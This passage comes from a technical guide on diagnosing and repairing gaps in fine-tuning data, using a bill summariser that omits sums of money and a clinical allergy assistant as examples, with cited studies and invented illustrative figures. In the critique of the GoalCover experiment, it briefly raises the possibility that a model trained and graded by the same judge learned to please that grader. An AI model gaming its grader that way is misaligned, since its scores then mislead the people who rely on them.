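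These omissions may be deliberate. According to a note on an old Library of Congress website, analysts at CRS, which is part of the Library, describe the most significant provisions of a new bill in about 250 words or fewer. They write a fuller digest only if the bill advances. Summaries without amounts may suit CRS's purpose, but they are bad training examples for a model whose users need the amounts.

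The grant bill also doesn't provide any money by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* distinguishes an authorisation, which gives a programme its legal basis, from an appropriation, which provides the funds. A summary that described the $10 million a year as money already provided would mislead readers, even though the figure is right.

### Four kinds of error and how to score them

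A summariser can get the grant bill's money wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount omitted | The summary describes the grants and gives no figure |
| Amount copied wrongly | "$100 million a year" |
| Amount attached to the wrong programme or year | "$10 million a year for administrative expenses" |
| Amounts added up wrongly | "$40 million in total", although five years at $10 million make $50 million |

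Counting these separately helps because they tend to have different causes. For example, weak arithmetic could explain a wrong total but not a missing figure. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of questions about company filings, similarly distinguishes between wrong units, wrong periods and calculation errors made with correct figures.

Two measures summarise how well a model reports amounts:

recall = amounts reported correctly / amounts the summary should report

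precision = amounts reported correctly / all amounts in the summary

An amount is correct only if the figure, the recipient and the year are all right. Suppose an invented bill authorises $40 million for rural clinics in 2027, $45 million for the clinics in 2028, $12 million for nurse training and $3 million for an audit. A model's summary gives $40 million for the clinics in 2027, $54 million for the clinics in 2028 and $12 million for nurse training. Two of its three amounts are correct, and the bill contains four, so

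recall = 2/4 = 50%

precision = 2/3 ≈ 67%.

If the summary had assigned the $12 million to the audit, a program that compared only the figures would have given the same scores. But only one amount would have been correct, so the true recall would have been 25% and the true precision 33%.

A lawyer should decide beforehand which amounts a summary has to include, because bills also contain fines, eligibility limits and background statistics, and few readers need all of them. Totals are easier to score separately, since a correct total doesn't appear anywhere in the bill. For bills that mention no sums of money, recall is undefined, so the developer can report how often the summaries contain a made-up amount.

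The rules for matching amounts also affect the score. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a measure of wrong numbers in summaries that accepts exact matches, values within 5%, and totals that follow from figures in the source. They tested it partly on what they call legal text, but that text came from news articles. A 5% tolerance is too loose for a bill, because it would accept $10.4 million in place of $10 million. The method links each number to the phrase it belongs to, but uses the link only to choose between matching numbers, so an amount attached to the wrong programme could still pass.

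Their score is also hard to interpret. If the source and the reference summary contain the same numbers, the published formula gives about 0.50 to a summary that reproduces all of them and about 0.30 to one with as many invented figures. Recall and precision are easier to understand and show which kind of error is more common.

A legal team could also set a threshold for serious errors. For example, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) treats a tax return as a substantial understatement if it falls short by more than $5,000 or 10% of the tax owed, whichever is larger.

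The grader should compare the amounts with the bill, not the official summary. Kornilova and Eidelman used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference summary. On the grant bill, a model that correctly added the $10 million would score slightly lower on ROUGE because the reference doesn't mention it.

An LLM judge can have the same problem. *Thomson* (2026) uses BillSum's test sets and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade summaries against the official ones for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. None of these scores is specific to money. If the official summary omits an amount, the judge might not mark a model down for omitting it too.

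### Why a bill about money may teach a model to omit it

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training pairs. In 6,000 of them, the bill contains an amount that the summary should report, but only 1,500 of those summaries report it. Only 15% of all the pairs therefore demonstrate the sub-skill, and 4,500 pairs teach the model to leave the amount out. A keyword count on the bills would put coverage at 60%.

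The model may report money even less often than its training summaries do. Fine-tuning teaches it to predict what those summaries contain. If nothing in a bill indicates whether its summary will mention the money, the model's best estimate is a 25% chance that it will. Many systems choose the most likely next word at every step, and a model used this way would nearly always leave the money out. Real bills probably contain some clues, such as how central the funding is, so the effect would be less extreme.

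Collecting more bills of the same kind wouldn't change these odds.

| Training set | Bills with amounts | Summaries that report them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Original plus 4,000 similar bills with amounts | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| Original with 4,500 summaries rewritten | 6,000 | 6,000 | 100% |

The remedy is to rewrite the 4,500 summaries so that they state the amounts, which requires no new bills. Deleting those pairs would also raise the share to 100%, but the developer would lose 45% of the dataset and everything else the model could learn from those summaries. The 4,000 pairs without amounts should stay, because the model learns from them that some summaries need no figures.

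GoalCover's keyword list could lead a developer to make this mistake. The list matched about three quarters of the pairs in the removal test, but that count doesn't measure how many summaries repeated an amount. After the removal, GoalCover recommended adding datasets with explicit financial details. Those datasets would help only if their summaries included the details.

Kornilova and Eidelman don't report how often BillSum's summaries repeat the amounts in the bills. They list "percent" and "average" among the words most typical of bills as opposed to summaries, which faintly suggests that analysts often drop figures. A developer could measure this with a program that extracts the amounts from each bill and its summary and matches them, and have a lawyer check a sample. Counting amounts would be better than counting summaries, because a summary that repeats only one of a bill's ten amounts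 is mostly an example of omission.

The developer should also check that each summary describes the version of the bill it is paired with. CRS labels its summaries by date and version. An amendment can change an amount, so a summary of the wrong version could teach the model to replace the figure in the bill with a different one.

### Testing the other explanations

Even if the training summaries omit most amounts, something else may be causing the model's errors.

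| Possible cause | Errors to expect | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amounts lie beyond the input limit | Omissions, mostly from the end of the bill | Move the section on money to the beginning | The model now reports the amounts |
| Digits count for little in the training loss | Wrong figures | Retrain on the same examples with more weight on the amounts | The model copies more figures correctly |
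| Weak arithmetic | Wrong totals | Give the model the correct amounts and ask only for the total | The total is still wrong |
| The instructions never asked for amounts | Omissions | Ask for every amount with its recipient and year | The amounts appear |

The input limit is a plausible cause because bills often authorise money near the end, as the grant bill does. BillSum's longest bills contain roughly 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Most current models accept far more, but a developer may have set a lower limit to save memory. Even if moving the section helps, the developer still has to check the saved input, because a model can also fail to use text it received.

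The software may also have cut off the bills during training. If a reference summary gives an amount from a removed section, the pair trains the model to state a figure that isn't in its input. Long bills could then cause invented amounts as well as missing ones, even after the developer raises the limit.

The training loss is a less obvious cause. Standard fine-tuning averages the loss over all the tokens in a summary, and the loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct one. Suppose a summary has 300 tokens, and four of them make up an amount. If the model gives each of those four a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the average loss rises by only

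4 × (ln 0.99 − ln 0.5) / 300 ≈ 0.009.

With an average loss of 1, that is less than 1%, but a model sampling from these probabilities would have only a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of getting the whole amount right. Giving the amounts more weight might therefore help the model copy them, but it wouldn't help with the 4,500 summaries that contain no amounts.

If the fine-tuned model includes the amounts when asked for them, the original prompt may have been too vague, or the request may have overridden a habit from training. The developer can distinguish these explanations by giving the base model the original prompt. If the base model reports the amounts, fine-tuning taught the omission, and if it doesn't, the prompt is at least part of the problem. A clearer prompt may be the easiest fix in both cases, but the developer should test it on new bills.

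The best evidence of a coverage gap would come from training one model on the original pairs and another on the same bills with corrected summaries. Suppose the corrections raise recall on new bills from 20% to 85%, while adding 4,000 ordinary bills with amounts leaves it at about 20%. If the prompt, input limit and training method stay the same, the summaries are the likely cause. Precision should also stay as high, and the model shouldn't add amounts to summaries of bills that have none. Otherwise, it may have learned that summaries contain money without learning to take the figures from the bill.

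### Measured errors in bills and financial summaries

According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026), CRS tested six general models over two years by having them summarise about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the results met its standards. The standards cover accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so the figure doesn't show how many summaries had errors about money. Some of the models may be out of date.

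CRS's director told Congress that more funding might allow the service to train a model on legislative data. If those data included its past summaries, the model would probably also learn how the analysts handled sums of money.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows, in a controlled experiment on financial summaries, that fine-tuning can cause the opposite failure. Li and Liu trained a small 2023 model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained another version on the same examples plus 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. All the models then summarised 240 texts, including 80 excerpts from real company reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, so any sum of money in their summaries was invented.

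The table shows how often a program flagged a summary for an invented amount with a currency sign or code.

| Text to summarise | Base model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no amounts | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with amounts | 35% | 90% | 85% |

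The base model's 35% comes from a fault in the program, which flagged amounts the model had copied correctly. But that fault can't explain the results for texts without amounts, where fine-tuning took the model from almost never inventing a sum to nearly always doing so.

Many of the invented amounts were stock phrases. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries by the model trained only on financial writing. Half of the summaries by the other fine-tuned model contained "USD 1011 million". A developer can check for this problem by searching summaries of unrelated bills for the same amount.

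Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations made the inventions worse. The overall rate of inventions rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts. In the other three groups, the rate stayed the same or fell. The extra training also included financial questions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the calculations.

It does show that better arithmetic isn't enough to stop a model from inventing amounts. In a separate test, a model trained only on calculations got 16 of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the base model got none right. Yet the model that combined calculations with financial writing still invented amounts in most of its summaries. For the bill summariser, this is a reason to keep bills that mention no money in the training data, and to test the model on such bills after rewriting the other summaries.

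### Errors in damages and tax calculations

Damages and tax cases are a harder test of arithmetic, because the model has to choose the right rule before it calculates. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, built a test of 743 questions from Chinese court documents about severance pay, work injuries and traffic accidents. An answer counts as correct only if the final amount matches exactly.

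Seven models fine-tuned for Chinese law averaged between 4% and 15%. One of them calculated 7,076 × 3 as 24,792, when the answer is 21,228. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extensive legal training tends to impair a model's general mathematical ability. But they didn't test the models' base versions, which may have been just as bad at arithmetic.

They also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 3,000 similar cases, using reinforcement learning.

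| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 18.8% |
| Rewarded for correct answers and the right format | 50.8% |
| Also rewarded for legal steps, with easier cases first | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model | 73.4% |

The gains show that the small model hadn't reached a fixed limit and that training on the sub-skill can greatly reduce errors. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the required answer format. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher without this training, which suggests that general ability also matters.

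Tax tests have measured general models without fine-tuning. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) gave four models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple US tax returns. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81.2% of the evaluated lines right but only 32.4% of complete returns. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised the share of correct returns to 52.0%.

Many of the small errors came from using the wrong method. For taxable income below $100,000, the tax authority requires a lookup table, but models often applied the percentage rates instead. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 when the table gives $2,792. Its arithmetic was correct, so more practice at multiplication wouldn't have helped.

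Newer models do better on a different test. *TaxLab*, from DAPLab at Columbia University, has 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year, in which an AI agent must also ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest of nine models. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, and the stronger models generally made their remaining errors on a few tax issues. Access to official tax guidance raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points, which suggests some of its errors came from not knowing the rules.

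Adding up a few amounts from a bill is much easier than preparing a tax return. If a strong current model gets the total wrong, the developer should first check whether the model used the right amounts. Weak arithmetic is a more plausible cause in a small fine-tuned model. Ordinary software can do the addition for either model.

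## Adding the missing data and checking that it worked

If the tests suggest a coverage gap, the developer can collect examples from experts, generate synthetic ones, correct existing ones, remove unhelpful ones, or supply the missing knowledge through retrieval. The choice depends on what the data lack and who can provide it.

| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collect expert examples | The sub-skill needs judgement that nobody has written down, such as how an allergist weighs conflicting findings | The cost limits the developer to too few examples |
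| Correct existing examples | The inputs are good but the answers are wrong, out of date or incomplete | The corrections teach a new bad habit, such as putting a sum in every summary |
| Generate synthetic examples | A stronger model can do the task, and someone can check its answers cheaply | The examples repeat the stronger model's mistakes |
| Remove examples | Some examples teach the wrong behaviour or have little to do with the job | The model loses whatever else those examples taught |
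| Retrieval | The missing facts are written down somewhere, especially if they change often | The search finds the wrong passage, or the model ignores the right one |

Developers can combine these methods. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, did so when it trained its own models in 2026. According to the *Thomson* report, it directed its experts towards topics that its existing training data covered thinly. For some of its synthetic examples, it started from documents that experts had already written. A model wrote questions that a document could answer, and a judge chose between candidate answers. The judge could consult the document, so it didn't have to rely on its own knowledge of the law.

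### GoalCover's training experiment

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested removal and synthetic examples on a financial task. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to turn government reports into short summaries with investment implications. The model wrote summaries, GPT-5 scored them from 1 to 5, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely.

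The filtered dataset consisted of reports with good support scores for the task's subgoals. For the synthetic dataset, a language model wrote examples based on the subgoals and on the judge's explanations of low scores, and a second model rejected weak examples. Every version was tested on the same 256 reports.

| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original | 9,216 | 3.77 |
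| Filtered | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Original and synthetic | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Filtered and synthetic | 6,584 | 4.20 |

Training on the filtered data gave a better model with fewer than half as many examples. The researchers conclude that GoalCover's scores help close gaps as well as detect them. But filtering can only remove reports that taught the model little or the wrong thing, so it can't supply a sub-skill that the data lack.

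Combining the original data with the synthetic examples gave a lower score than using the synthetic examples alone (3.92 against 4.02). This also suggests that the original data contained a lot of unhelpful material. If they had only lacked certain sub-skills, adding synthetic examples of those sub-skills should have worked at least as well as using the synthetic examples alone.

The researchers also reported results for ten subgoals, which are types of report more than separate skills.

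| Type of report | Test reports | Original | Filtered | Filtered and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative with few numbers | 113 | 3.808 | 4.227 | 4.227 |
| Charts without explanation | 81 | 3.752 | 4.214 | 4.236 |
| About one country | 78 | 3.724 | 4.214 | 4.170 |
| Very long | 121 | 3.790 | 4.216 | 4.216 |
| Mixed or conflicting signals | 124 | 3.785 | 4.219 | 4.219 |
| Central bank statements | 9 | 3.728 | 4.267 | 4.139 |
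| Government budget updates | 72 | 3.783 | 4.236 | 4.178 |
| Economic outlooks | 20 | 3.805 | 4.213 | 4.162 |
| About one industry | 70 | 3.843 | 4.245 | 4.204 |
| Malformed inputs | 27 | 3.837 | 4.206 | 4.159 |

Filtering raised the score for every subgoal by a similar amount, between 0.37 and 0.54 points. If it had repaired particular gaps, the gains should have been large for poorly supported types of report and small for the rest. The similar gains are consistent with a general improvement in the data, but they don't rule out repaired gaps, because the subgoals overlap. The subgoal counts add up to 715 for 256 reports, so the average report belongs to almost three subgoals, and an improvement on one type would raise the scores of several.

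The paper notes that central bank statements gained the most and suggests that specialised material benefits most from filtering. But that result comes from nine reports. If the gain had a standard deviation of half a point across reports, the standard error of the average would be 0.17 points, which is larger than the 0.05-point lead over the next-largest gain.

Adding synthetic data to the filtered data raised the overall score from 4.12 to 4.20, but it raised the score on only one subgoal and lowered it on six. The scores on the other three stayed the same to three decimal places. Two different models are unlikely to have identical averages on three groups of more than 110 reports, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

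The filtered model's overall score of 4.12 is also hard to reconcile with its ten subgoal scores, which are all higher and average 4.22 when weighted by the number of reports. The gap could arise if the model did badly on reports that belong to few or no subgoals. For example, if a tenth of the reports belonged to no subgoal and the rest averaged 4.22, that tenth would need to average about 3.2, roughly the score of the untrained model.

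However, the same reports produced no such difference for the model trained on the original data (3.79 weighted, 3.77 overall) or the one trained on filtered and synthetic data (4.21 and 4.20). If those reports caused the difference, the synthetic examples would have had to help mainly with reports outside the subgoals they were written for. It seems more likely that the overall and subgoal scores came from different runs or rounds of grading, or that one of them is wrong. If 4.22 is the better estimate for the filtered model, adding the synthetic data did not improve the score.

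The experiment is reasonable evidence that choosing data to fit a goal can improve a model. To show that the subgoals mattered, the researchers would have needed another set of 4,375 reports chosen only for general quality. They would also have needed a different grader, since GPT-5 provided both the training rewards and the test scores, and the model may have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly.

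### Training on the skills a model lacks

He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, did compare targeted data with other data of the same size. They worked with small models on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the teacher. Their method has three steps:

1. The student model answers validation questions, and another model scores each step of its answers. A question counts as difficult if the final step or the average step scores low, or if any earlier step scores very low.
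2. The teacher reads the student's answers to the difficult questions and picks the missing skills from a fixed list. The result is a profile of how often the student lacks each skill.
3. The researchers build a training set from this profile. They either select existing questions that need the missing skills, in proportion to how often each skill was missing, or have the teacher write new ones. They keep a new question only if at least two of the teacher's own answers to it agree.

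Every training set below had about 9,500 examples. The figures are percentages of MATH test questions answered correctly.

| Training set | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| All original questions, with extra solutions | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| Hardest questions only | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| Questions similar to the difficult ones | 46.0 | 57.5 |
| New questions based on the similar ones | 48.8 | 56.4 |
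| Questions selected for missing skills | 51.5 | 58.4 |
| Questions written for missing skills | 50.2 | 59.4 |

Selecting questions by missing skill improved the Llama model by 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 for untargeted retraining. The advantage was smaller for Qwen.

One of the failed questions shows why choosing by similarity worked less well. The model had to find a number that determines the shape of an ellipse. It handled the geometry correctly but made a mistake solving the final equation. With the similarity method, the teacher wrote another question about ellipses, while with the skill method it wrote an equation to solve. Similarly, if the clinical assistant gets a question about a child's allergy medicine wrong because it can't adjust a dose for weight, more questions about allergies may not help.

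The models often lacked basic skills, such as arithmetic and solving equations, even though they had already trained on similar questions. So the result shows that targeted practice can fix a weakness, but not that a lack of examples caused it. Maths answers are also easier to check than clinical advice, and a teacher model can't reliably identify a missing medical skill that it lacks itself. The tests covered only maths, so they don't show whether the models got worse at anything else.

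### Legal models trained in 2026

Legal companies have trained much larger models. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes reinforcement learning on the company's Legal Agent Benchmark. On 180 test tasks, the open model GLM-5.1 met 85.3% of the criteria before training and 91.3% after. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%. Both versions used the same harness, so changes to the software around the model don't explain the gains.

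Before training, the model failed about 1,500 criteria. Harvey found that after training it passed 243 of these because it had become more exact. Previously, it tended to round figures in its calculations, for example from 1.9 to 2. It passed another 185 because it now reliably produced a finished document, and 70 because it stuck more closely to its sources. A third of the original failures therefore came from general working habits, which training on almost any kind of legal task might have improved.

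The gains were uneven, and performance fell slightly in legal domains that were poorly represented in the data. Harvey suggests rebalancing the data and adding targeted training. That would be the right fix if a coverage gap caused the regressions, but they may be due to chance. The benchmark has 24 practice areas, so the 180 test tasks average fewer than eight per area, and the poorly represented areas probably had even fewer.

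Harvey built its next model, Tenet, by training the open model Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks, using a mixture of synthetic, public and expert data. On held-out tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. On a separate set of 50 contract tasks, the gain was two points, or one task.

Tenet also did better than Kimi K3 on two outside benchmarks that it had not seen in training, which suggests that it learned more than the format of Harvey's own tasks. But on one of them, which covers corporate law tasks, Harvey compared Tenet's score in Harvey's own harness with published scores for other models. That harness alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so training can't account for the whole difference. Tenet still did well on tests of legal knowledge, such as classifying contract clauses.

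The *Thomson* report gives more detail about forgetting. Thomson Reuters first trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B to follow published principles, such as neutrality on contested political questions, and called the result Snowdon. It then trained Snowdon on 200 billion tokens, split about equally among its own documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents and general text. Further training on preferred answers and legal research tasks produced Thomson.

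The main legal results are grouped by type of work, such as summarising or understanding contracts, instead of by practice area, so they can't show whether Thomson is weak in, say, immigration law. But the intermediate model's scores help show which stage caused each change.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal summarisation | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
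| Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

Legal summarisation improved by 7.5 points, but 5.4 of those came in the first stage, when law was only one of many topics. Contract understanding improved only in that stage. A developer who compared just the first and last models would have attributed both gains to the legal documents. Performance on the Legal Agent Benchmark fell sharply at first, but the later training more than made up for the loss.

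Thomson scored lower than Qwen3.5-397B on factuality and robustness as well as coding, although the report calls coding the only domain with mild forgetting. Most of the decline came before the main legal training. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Thomson's 5.7-point drop is about five tasks. But the smaller Thomson model showed the same pattern, which makes chance less likely to be the explanation.

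Thomson Reuters tried several ways to limit forgetting. Gentler training on the new documents preserved more of the model's general ability, but the model learned less about law. Training harder and then merging the weights with the earlier model's gave better results for both general ability and legal knowledge. The company also avoided a separate stage of standard fine-tuning because it had found that this caused rapid forgetting, even with a broad mixture of examples.

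### Training or retrieval for missing facts

Training on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. For *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) fine-tuned five commercial models through OpenAI's and Google's services. The training questions covered new facts, such as recent news and invented people, and changes to existing facts, such as revised medical guidelines.

After up to 30 passes through the new facts, OpenAI's models could repeat the training answers almost perfectly. But across all five models, average accuracy on altered questions was only 37% for new facts and 19% for changed ones. These averages reflect failures to memorise as well as to generalise, because they include Google's two models, which failed to learn even the training answers.

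The harder questions required the models to apply a fact. Training on the details of invented people raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 38% to 45% on simple yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether someone weighed more than 150 pounds. No other model improved more, and none of the models got better at comparing two people.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the commercial fine-tuning services of the time did not reliably give models new knowledge. Finding a fact in an audit of the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned it.

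Training on facts can still work. The model trained on hospital notes in the clinical case learned many abbreviations its base model didn't know. Each common abbreviation probably appeared in many different notes, while Wu and colleagues mostly trained on one question and answer per fact. Varied examples may therefore matter as much as the number of facts. The format of the examples matters too. In *M-QALM*, models trained on multiple-choice medical questions improved on new multiple-choice tests, while models trained on written answers seemed mainly to learn the expected form of an answer.

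Retrieval is usually the better choice for facts that change. One update in *FineTuneBench* was that US regulators had extended their approval of pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug, from adults to children aged six and over. A developer using retrieval can replace the old document the same day, while one using fine-tuning has to retrain the model and make sure that the old answer doesn't come back. Retrieval also avoids the risk, described earlier, that training on new facts makes the model invent others.

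But Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did not reliably use retrieved information, especially when it conflicted with what the models had already learned. Retrieval also can't teach a skill. The sums are already in the legal summariser's input, so retrieving more documents wouldn't stop it from leaving them out.

The clinical assistant probably needs both repairs. A relevant textbook passage seemed to fix about 29 of its 90 failures on allergy questions. Retrieval could therefore fix at most about 29 if it always found the right passage, and about 23 if it found it 80% of the time. Another 18 questions remained wrong even with the passage and would need worked examples or a stronger model.

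Giving a system more sources can also make it worse. In the *Thomson* report, legal experts compared answers from the full system, which could search legal databases and news, with answers from reduced versions. On legal questions, they preferred the full system to one with only news search by 57% to 24%, but preferred it to the model alone by only 41% to 40%. The version with only news search may have done worse because it relied on news articles to answer legal questions. The experts may also have missed errors that they could have found only by checking the sources.

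A model can also learn from a collection of documents and still search it. Harvey trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the files of a fictional law firm, so that it stored some of the firm's knowledge in its weights and some in written notes. On tasks that required finding earlier cases, its criteria score rose by more than 15%. It also used 58% fewer tokens because its searches were better targeted.

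### Checking the repair

The developer needs new cases of the sub-skill to test whether the repair worked, because they have read the original questions and chosen training examples to fix the model's failures on them. The new cases shouldn't resemble the added examples too closely. Thomson Reuters removed training text that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test question. This wouldn't catch a synthetic example that restates a test question in different words, so the developer should also search for examples with similar meanings.

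The new cases should test whether the model can apply what it learned and whether it knows when not to. After training on the pitolisant update, a developer could ask:

- the same question in different words
- whether the drug is an option for a seven-year-old with narcolepsy, which it now is
- whether the approval covers a five-year-old, which it doesn't

Without the last question, a model that approves the drug for every child would pass. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the date in news questions to one in the future. The models should have declined to answer, but all of them did poorly. The equivalent test for the legal summariser is a bill that mentions no money.

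The developer also has to retest every other sub-skill, because a small loss on common questions can outweigh a large gain on rare ones. Suppose that allergy questions are 2% of what users ask. If the repair raises accuracy on them by 14 points but lowers it by one point on everything else, the change in overall accuracy is

0.02 × 14 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.7 points.

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose the repair corrects 5% of the answers in another slice and makes a different 5% wrong. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would be about ±4.4 points. The developer would see no drop but couldn't rule out a loss of four points. Ruling out a loss of more than three points would take about 430 questions. It helps to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and to make each slice big enough to detect it.

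Testing after each stage of training shows where a loss occurred, as it did with Snowdon. Full tests after every stage can be expensive. Thomson Reuters used a small selection of test questions to monitor the model during development and kept a larger set, including several tests, for the end. This also reduced the risk of tuning the model to its final tests.

If an LLM judge provided the training rewards or chose the training examples, a different judge should grade the results, and specialists should grade a sample of them.

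Finally, the developer should compare this gain with the gain from adding the same number of general examples, as in the comparison of three training sets. The results below are invented.

| Training data | Accuracy on 300 new allergy questions |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Original and 1,500 general medical examples | 74% |
| Original and 1,500 allergy examples | 84% |

Adding allergy examples raised accuracy by 14 points. General medical examples would have raised it by 4, so the other 10 points are evidence that the assistant needed allergy examples in particular.

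## Deciding whether to deploy with a known gap

A gap may remain even after the developer tries to fix it. After training on 1,500 extra allergy examples, the invented assistant still gets 16% of new allergy questions wrong. The developer can restrict its use for allergy questions or delay the release.

Whether to delay deployment depends partly on the cause of the failure. If errors were still falling when the training examples ran out, collecting more could be worth a delay of a few months. If the model has reached a limit, waiting for more data would not help. If the cause is unclear, the developer can't predict which related questions will fail, so any restriction on the model's use should cover more than the questions that failed. For example, an assistant that fails at allergy questions because it can't adjust doses for weight will probably fail at questions about children's antibiotics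 too.

### Ways to limit the harm

The easiest restriction to add is a notice that the assistant isn't for allergy questions, but a clinician who asks about a rash may not yet know that an allergy caused it. A notice suits the legal summariser better, because if every summary begins with a statement that it leaves out sums of money, readers don't have to work out whether the warning applies to them.

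A developer can also have software recognise the affected cases and send them to a person. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions a month, of which 200 are about allergy, and the software recognises 90% of these. The assistant answers the other 20 unsupervised and gets about three wrong. It may get more wrong, because the software is most likely to miss unusual questions, such as one about a child who vomits after eating eggs. The software needs its own test slice with questions like this. If the software wrongly flags 3% of the other questions, allergists will receive 474 questions a month, and most won't be about allergy.

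The larger risk may be that reviewers accept wrong drafts. If they see the assistant's 180 allergy drafts, they will have about 29 wrong ones to catch. In the mammogram study described earlier, very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Allergists who did no better would let about 16 of the 29 errors through, five times as many as the software missed. Fluent text may be harder to doubt than a rating. Reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the draft, though this would lose most of the time saved. The developer can also insert drafts with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

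A program can search bills for sums of money and alert a lawyer, though it may miss bills that provide money without giving a figure.

Training the model to decline allergy questions creates the same recognition problem, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to recognise when it can't answer, as it did with OpenBioLLM-70B. A model can also decline too often, which makes it less useful. A user who has seen the assistant decline some allergy questions may put more trust in its answers to others.

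Waiting avoids these problems, but clinicians also go without the assistant for the 98% of questions that aren't about allergy. They may turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested on their questions. Waiting makes the most sense when the developer is collecting cases and has decided what result would end the delay.

### How much testing a claim of safety needs

To lift the restrictions on a sub-skill, the developer needs evidence that serious errors are rare. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is

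0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A model with a serious error rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 test cases less than 5% of the time, so passing all of them supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, showing that the rate is below p at this confidence takes about 3/p cases, or more if the test finds even one serious error.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no serious errors | Cases needed with one |
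|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| Rate below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| Rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each error until the result looks acceptable would make the claim weaker than it appears. A good model can also fail the test by chance. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.2%, it has a 45% chance of making at least one in 300 cases.

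These counts apply to each sub-skill, so ten sub-skills need about 3,000 cases. Suppose a developer instead spreads 300 cases evenly over ten sub-skills, and the model makes serious errors in 5% of allergy cases but in none of the others. The model has a 21% chance of making no serious errors in the test, because only 30 of the cases are about allergies. Even 300 cases per sub-skill may not be enough for a claim about all ten together. If the true rate of serious errors were 1% in every sub-skill, there would be a 40% chance of seeing none in at least one sub-skill. To be 95% confident that all ten rates are below 1%, the developer would need about 530 cases per sub-skill, with no serious errors in any of them.

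Rare specialties seldom have 300 cases. If a pilot produces 1,000 questions a month and 2% are about allergy, collecting that many takes 15 months. For a specialty that accounts for 0.2% of questions, it takes more than 12 years. Training and each retest after a repair also need separate cases. Published collections are often too small to help. *LiveMedBench* averaged only 56 cases in its 35 smaller specialties. Specialists can invent cases, but these will mostly test for problems they already expect.

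A developer who finds no serious errors in 40 allergy cases can claim only that the serious error rate is probably below about 7%. That might be acceptable if an allergist independently answers every question, but not if patients act on the assistant's advice alone.

### What to record

A written record lets someone who didn't run the tests see what conclusions the tests support. It should list every sub-skill, including untested ones, because a missing row is easy to overlook. It should also identify the exact model, prompt and software that produced the results. The figures in these two entries are invented.

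| | Allergy questions | Sums of money in bills |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,500 added questions, with a sample checked by an allergist | 6,000 bills with amounts, all with corrected summaries |
| Test cases | 300 new questions | 200 new bills with amounts and 100 without |
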